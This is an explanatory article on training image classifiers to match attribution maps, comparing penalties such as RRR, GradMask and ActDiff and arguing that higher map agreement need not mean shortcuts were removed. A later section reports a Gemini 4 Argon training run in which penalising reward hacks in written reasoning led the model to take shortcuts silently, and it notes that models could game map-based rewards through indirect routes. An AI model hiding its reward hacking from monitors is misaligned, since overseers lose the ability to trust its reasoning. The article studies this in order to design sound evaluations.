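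RRR = Σ [∂(log p₀ + log p₁) / ∂xᵢ]², summed over the pixels outside the region

A variant called GradMask uses z₀ and z₁, the network's scores for the two classes before it converts them to probabilities:

GradMask = √(Σ [∂|z₁ − z₀| / ∂xᵢ]²), summed over the same pixels

Unlike the GradMask penalty, the RRR penalty shrinks when the network is unsure, because the gradient it squares equals (p₀ − p₁) × ∂(z₁ − z₀)/∂xᵢ. Suppose the gap between a smile classifier's two scores grows by 2 for each unit of hair darkness. The RRR penalty for hair is (0.8 × 2)² = 2.56 when the network gives "smiling" a probability of 0.9, but only (0.2 × 2)² = 0.16 when the probability is 0.6. The GradMask penalty is 2 in both cases. A network can therefore lower its RRR penalty by becoming less confident, without relying any less on hair.

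ActDiff doesn't use an attribution map. It shuffles the pixels outside the region and penalises the change in h, the network's internal state at one layer:

ActDiff = ‖h(x) − h(x with the outside pixels shuffled)‖

A network whose penalty is zero cannot be using the arrangement of the background, but it could still be using the background's average brightness, because shuffling doesn't change that.

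### Crosses and chest X-rays

In *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) introduced ActDiff and asked whether better agreement goes with better performance on new data. Their first task was to have a network tell drawings of one cross from drawings of two. In the 500 training images, the position of a small box in one of the bottom corners also indicated the answer. The test images reversed the corners, so a network that used the box would get every image wrong.

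Ordinary training produced that result, an AUC of 0. ActDiff networks learned to count the crosses. RRR and GradMask kept the network from depending on the box, but their training was unstable and they never reached the best performance. Overall, networks whose maps overlapped more with the crosses (a higher IoU) also had a higher AUC.

The results were different for chest X-rays. In one task, networks had to detect an enlarged heart using images from two hospital collections. In training, 90% of the patients with the condition came from one collection, and in the test 90% came from the other. The rule region was a circle that left out the edges of the image, because some differences between the collections were far from the lungs. In the other task, networks had to detect pneumonia, and the direction of the X-ray (front to back or back to front) predicted the disease in a similarly skewed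 way. The rule region was a set of boxes around the signs of pneumonia.

The table also includes two methods that use the same regions. "Adversarial" training makes it hard for a second network to tell from the internal state whether the outside pixels were shuffled. "Shuffled only" means ordinary training on shuffled images. The scores are averages over ten runs, and the IoU is for input gradients:

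| Training | Site: AUC | Site: IoU | View: AUC | View: IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Shuffled only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |

In the view task, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 while its IoU fell slightly. GradMask had the highest IoU but did no better than guessing. In the site task, GradMask and ActDiff improved both measures, but training on shuffled images gave the highest AUC and lowered the IoU. Across the six rows, the rank correlation between AUC and IoU is about 0.4 for the site task and −0.5 for the view task. Six rows are too few to give either correlation much weight, but Viviano and colleagues also found no clear relationship across the individual training runs.

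They suggest two reasons. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so a filter learned inside the region can also respond to something outside it, and the map will show that response. The confounder can also be inside the region. The direction of an X-ray changes how the lungs look, so a network can use this confounder without relying on anything outside the lungs.

The penalties also hurt performance when there was no confounder to remove. On heart images without the skew, ordinary training had an AUC of 0.93 and ActDiff only 0.63. A much weaker penalty raised ActDiff's AUC to 0.93, but for pneumonia, ActDiff with the weaker penalty still had an AUC of only 0.61, compared with 0.76 for ordinary training.

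Choosing λ was also difficult. In the main experiments, the researchers chose it using validation images that had the same reversed pattern as the test images. When the validation images had the same skew as the training data, the researchers had no way to choose a good value, so they set λ to 1. ActDiff then had an AUC of 0.83 on the pneumonia validation images and 0.33 on the test images, slightly worse than the 0.37 for ordinary training. These methods therefore need some data in which the shortcut fails, even if nobody knows what the shortcut is.

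Viviano and colleagues doubted that attribution maps are useful for diagnosing poor generalisation. This conclusion may be too broad, because their samples were small and their shifts were extreme, but the results are good evidence that a higher IoU is not a substitute for a test on changed data.

### Later work that tested changed data

A penalty on regions can work only if the shortcut lies outside the region the network should use. *Learning to Look* (Yang, Bhusal and Rastogi, 2025) tested RRR on two sets of handwritten digits. In the first, a grey patch at the edge of the image indicated the digit, and RRR raised accuracy from 52.8% to 99.0%. In the second, each digit had its own colour in training, and the test reversed the colours. RRR scored 0.1%, the same as ordinary training. The colour is in the same pixels as the digit, so penalising the network for using other pixels doesn't discourage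 it from using colour.

Other methods did better on the coloured digits. Concept distillation, which uses example images of a concept instead of a region, reached 50.9% accuracy. The researchers' own method reached 64.9%. It takes its target maps from a model that links images and text. For this dataset, the researchers narrowed each map to a thin band around the digit's outline, which presumably favoured shape over colour.

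The quality of the region matters too. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Attribution to Action*, trained networks on four collections of everyday photographs with different sources of target region. One source was SAM, a general program for outlining objects. Another was simply the brightness of each pixel, which has no particular connection with the object. Their own method, ALIGN, trains a second network to draw the regions:

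| Target region | VOC2007 | LabelMe | Caltech101 | SUN09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.61% | 80.31% | 99.95% | 81.76% |
| SAM outlines | 85.51% | 77.66% | 99.80% | 79.70% |
| Brightness | 86.90% | 78.79% | 99.86% | 80.13% |
| ALIGN | 86.91% | 80.23% | 99.98% | 82.54% |

The SAM outlines lowered accuracy on all four collections and did slightly worse than brightness on each, which suggests that a sensible-looking outline can still be a poor training target. SAM sometimes outlined the surroundings instead of the object.

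Hong and colleagues then trained on one collection and tested on the others. ALIGN was the best of five methods in 8 of the 12 combinations, but worse than ordinary training in the other 4. Averaging their figures gives 65.9% for ALIGN and 64.6% for ordinary training. This modest gain doesn't come from agreement with a human rule, because ALIGN's second network picks out the parts of the image that keep the classifier confident. If the classifier relies on grass to recognise cows, the "correct" region could include the grass.

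### Later work that mainly reported agreement

Several recent methods raise agreement considerably, but their published tests don't show whether the networks stopped using shortcuts.

Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, trained 224 networks to detect seven conditions on chest X-rays. Their penalty keeps the top half of the pixels in a Grad-CAM map and measures how many fall outside the radiologists' boxes:

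penalty = 1 − (top pixels inside the boxes / all top pixels)

The penalty is one minus the evidence precision. As the penalty grew stronger, median accuracy on ordinary test images stayed about the same. The share of total importance inside the boxes rose, but the evidence precision of the top pixels, which the penalty is supposed to improve, fell.

Faruqui and Dubey see this as a trade-off between broad and concentrated maps. The formula may also be part of the problem. Once the program divides the map into selected and unselected pixels, a tiny change in the network's weights usually leaves the selection unchanged, so the penalty can't guide training. The program may have used a smoother version, but that would differ from the quantity reported. Selecting the top half of the pixels also limits precision. If the boxes cover a fifth of the X-ray, precision can't exceed 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, however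 good the map is.

Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, avoid the cut-off by comparing average importance inside and outside an outline of the object:

loss = classification error + λ × (average outside − average inside)

They trained six network designs on breast ultrasound scans, pets and flowers. For comparison, they trained the same designs with rougher target regions from CLIP, the image-and-text model that TextCAM also uses. For one of the designs, a Swin transformer, the results were:

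| | CAMAL: IoU | CLIP regions: IoU | CAMAL: accuracy | CLIP regions: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast scans | 38.0% | 2.8% | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| Pets | 73.2% | 5.1% | 90.6% | 91.5% |
| Flowers | 72.3% | 12.5% | 97.3% | 98.1% |

Agreement differs greatly, but the accuracies are almost the same. CAMAL was more accurate than the CLIP version in 9 of the 18 combinations of design and dataset. It was more accurate than ordinary training in 16, so this kind of training may well help, but the improvement doesn't seem to depend on a high IoU. All the accuracy tests used images from the same datasets as the training, so they can't show what would happen if a shortcut stopped working.

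Hundal and colleagues also ran deletion and insertion tests, which are a useful check because the loss does not use them. Compared with the CLIP version, CAMAL's deletion score was 39% lower and its insertion score 35% higher, both improvements. But the two versions are different networks, and the deletion test removes pixels in the order given by each network's own map. CAMAL's maps cover the object, and removing the object would probably make either network lose confidence. Deleting the same pixels for both networks would show whether CAMAL had changed what the network relies on or only improved the map.

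*Saliency-R1* applies the idea to models that answer questions about images after reasoning in words. To build its map, it first estimates how much each part of the image contributed to the words of the reasoning, then how much those words contributed to the answer. The model writes eight responses to each question, and each response earns a reward for a correct answer, the right format and the share of the map inside a human-drawn box. Training makes responses with above-average rewards more likely.

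With this reward, the most important point was inside the box for 38.6% of questions, compared with 32.6% for the same training without it. Average accuracy on nine benchmarks was 1.5 points higher. Rewarding only the map, not the correct answer, lowered accuracy by just 0.6 points. This suggests that directing a model to the relevant part of an image can improve its answers. But none of the main experiments involved planting or reversing a shortcut.

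The maps may also be less reliable after training. Deletion and insertion tests gave good results on a 3-billion-parameter version of the model, but only without this training. The map counts only direct contributions from the image, because indirect ones are small in ordinary models and take a lot of computation to calculate. If training rewards the model based on its map, the model could learn to send more information through indirect routes, which don't affect the reward. Repeating the deletion test on the trained model would help detect this.

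### Changing the explanation without changing the reasons

Researchers have deliberately retrained networks to change their attribution maps greatly while keeping their answers almost the same. An explanation loss can unintentionally encourage the same effect.

Suppose a smile classifier's output depends only on hair darkness, measured from 0 to 1. The output is 0 when darkness is below 0.4, 1 when it is above 0.6, and rises linearly in between. If every photograph has a darkness near 0.1 or 0.9, the gradient of the output with respect to darkness is zero in all of them, so RRR adds no penalty. Yet changing the darkness from 0.9 to 0.1 changes the output from 1 to 0.

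Rewarding importance inside the region can fail in a different way. Consider a network with this output:

output = hair darkness + 5 × (left corner of the mouth − right corner of the mouth)

If the two corners are equally bright in every photograph, the bracket is always 0 and the answer depends only on the hair. But the gradients have size 5 for each corner and 1 for the hair, so the share of attribution inside the mouth region is 10/11 = 0.91. Removing the bracket would reduce this share to 0 without changing any answer.

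A theorem in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) shows that if two networks have identical gradient, integrated gradient or occlusion maps for every possible input, their outputs can differ only by a constant. An explanation loss doesn't meet this condition, because it checks the map only on the training images, and only against a rough outline. In the first example, the hair gradient is zero at every photograph but large between 0.4 and 0.6, where there are no photographs.

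Real networks won't necessarily find such solutions, and ActDiff's improvement on pneumonia shows that a penalty can change what a network uses. The examples show only that we can't tell from a lower penalty alone whether a network has changed what it uses or found one of these solutions.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Google ran into a similar problem while developing its Gemini 4 Argon model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut, also called a reward hack, is a solution that earns a good mark without properly doing the task. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

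Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's safety report. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of related words, fell by 61%. Over the same period, features of solutions that typically indicate a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number taken silently would have risen from about 11 to 46, and the number mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80. Anyone who counted only the mentions would have seen an improvement, even though the network was taking more shortcuts.

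In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. The penalty therefore probably caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run, although this is only one pair of runs. Google gives the incident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Training can improve the attribution map or written reasoning that people inspect without fixing the underlying problem. A fixed formula calculates the map from the network, but the model writes its reasoning itself and can probably change the wording more easily than it can change a map.

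### Testing with something the loss did not use

Researchers can guard against this by judging the trained network with a test that played no part in its loss. A second attribution method is better than nothing, but it may share the weaknesses of the first. Changing the input is a more direct test. If a smile classifier was trained with a penalty for relying on hair, researchers can recolour the hair and see whether the answer changes.

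The test has to differ from the training. ActDiff shuffles the background during training, so passing another shuffling test would prove little. Replacing the background with one from a different photograph would be more informative. Similarly, a network trained on cases that fail one condition of a rule needs to be tested on some cases that fail two.

A test is also no longer independent if researchers use it to choose λ or to pick the best of many networks. They need one changed dataset for those decisions and another for the final test, preferably with a different kind of change. Viviano and colleagues used separate images for the two purposes, but both sets had the same reversal, so their results don't show how the chosen networks would handle a different kind of change.

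Two comparison networks are also worth training, one with no penalty and one with a deliberately meaningless region, such as the brightness maps that Hong and colleagues used. If the meaningless region improves the final result as much as the expert's outline does, the improvement did not come from following the rule.
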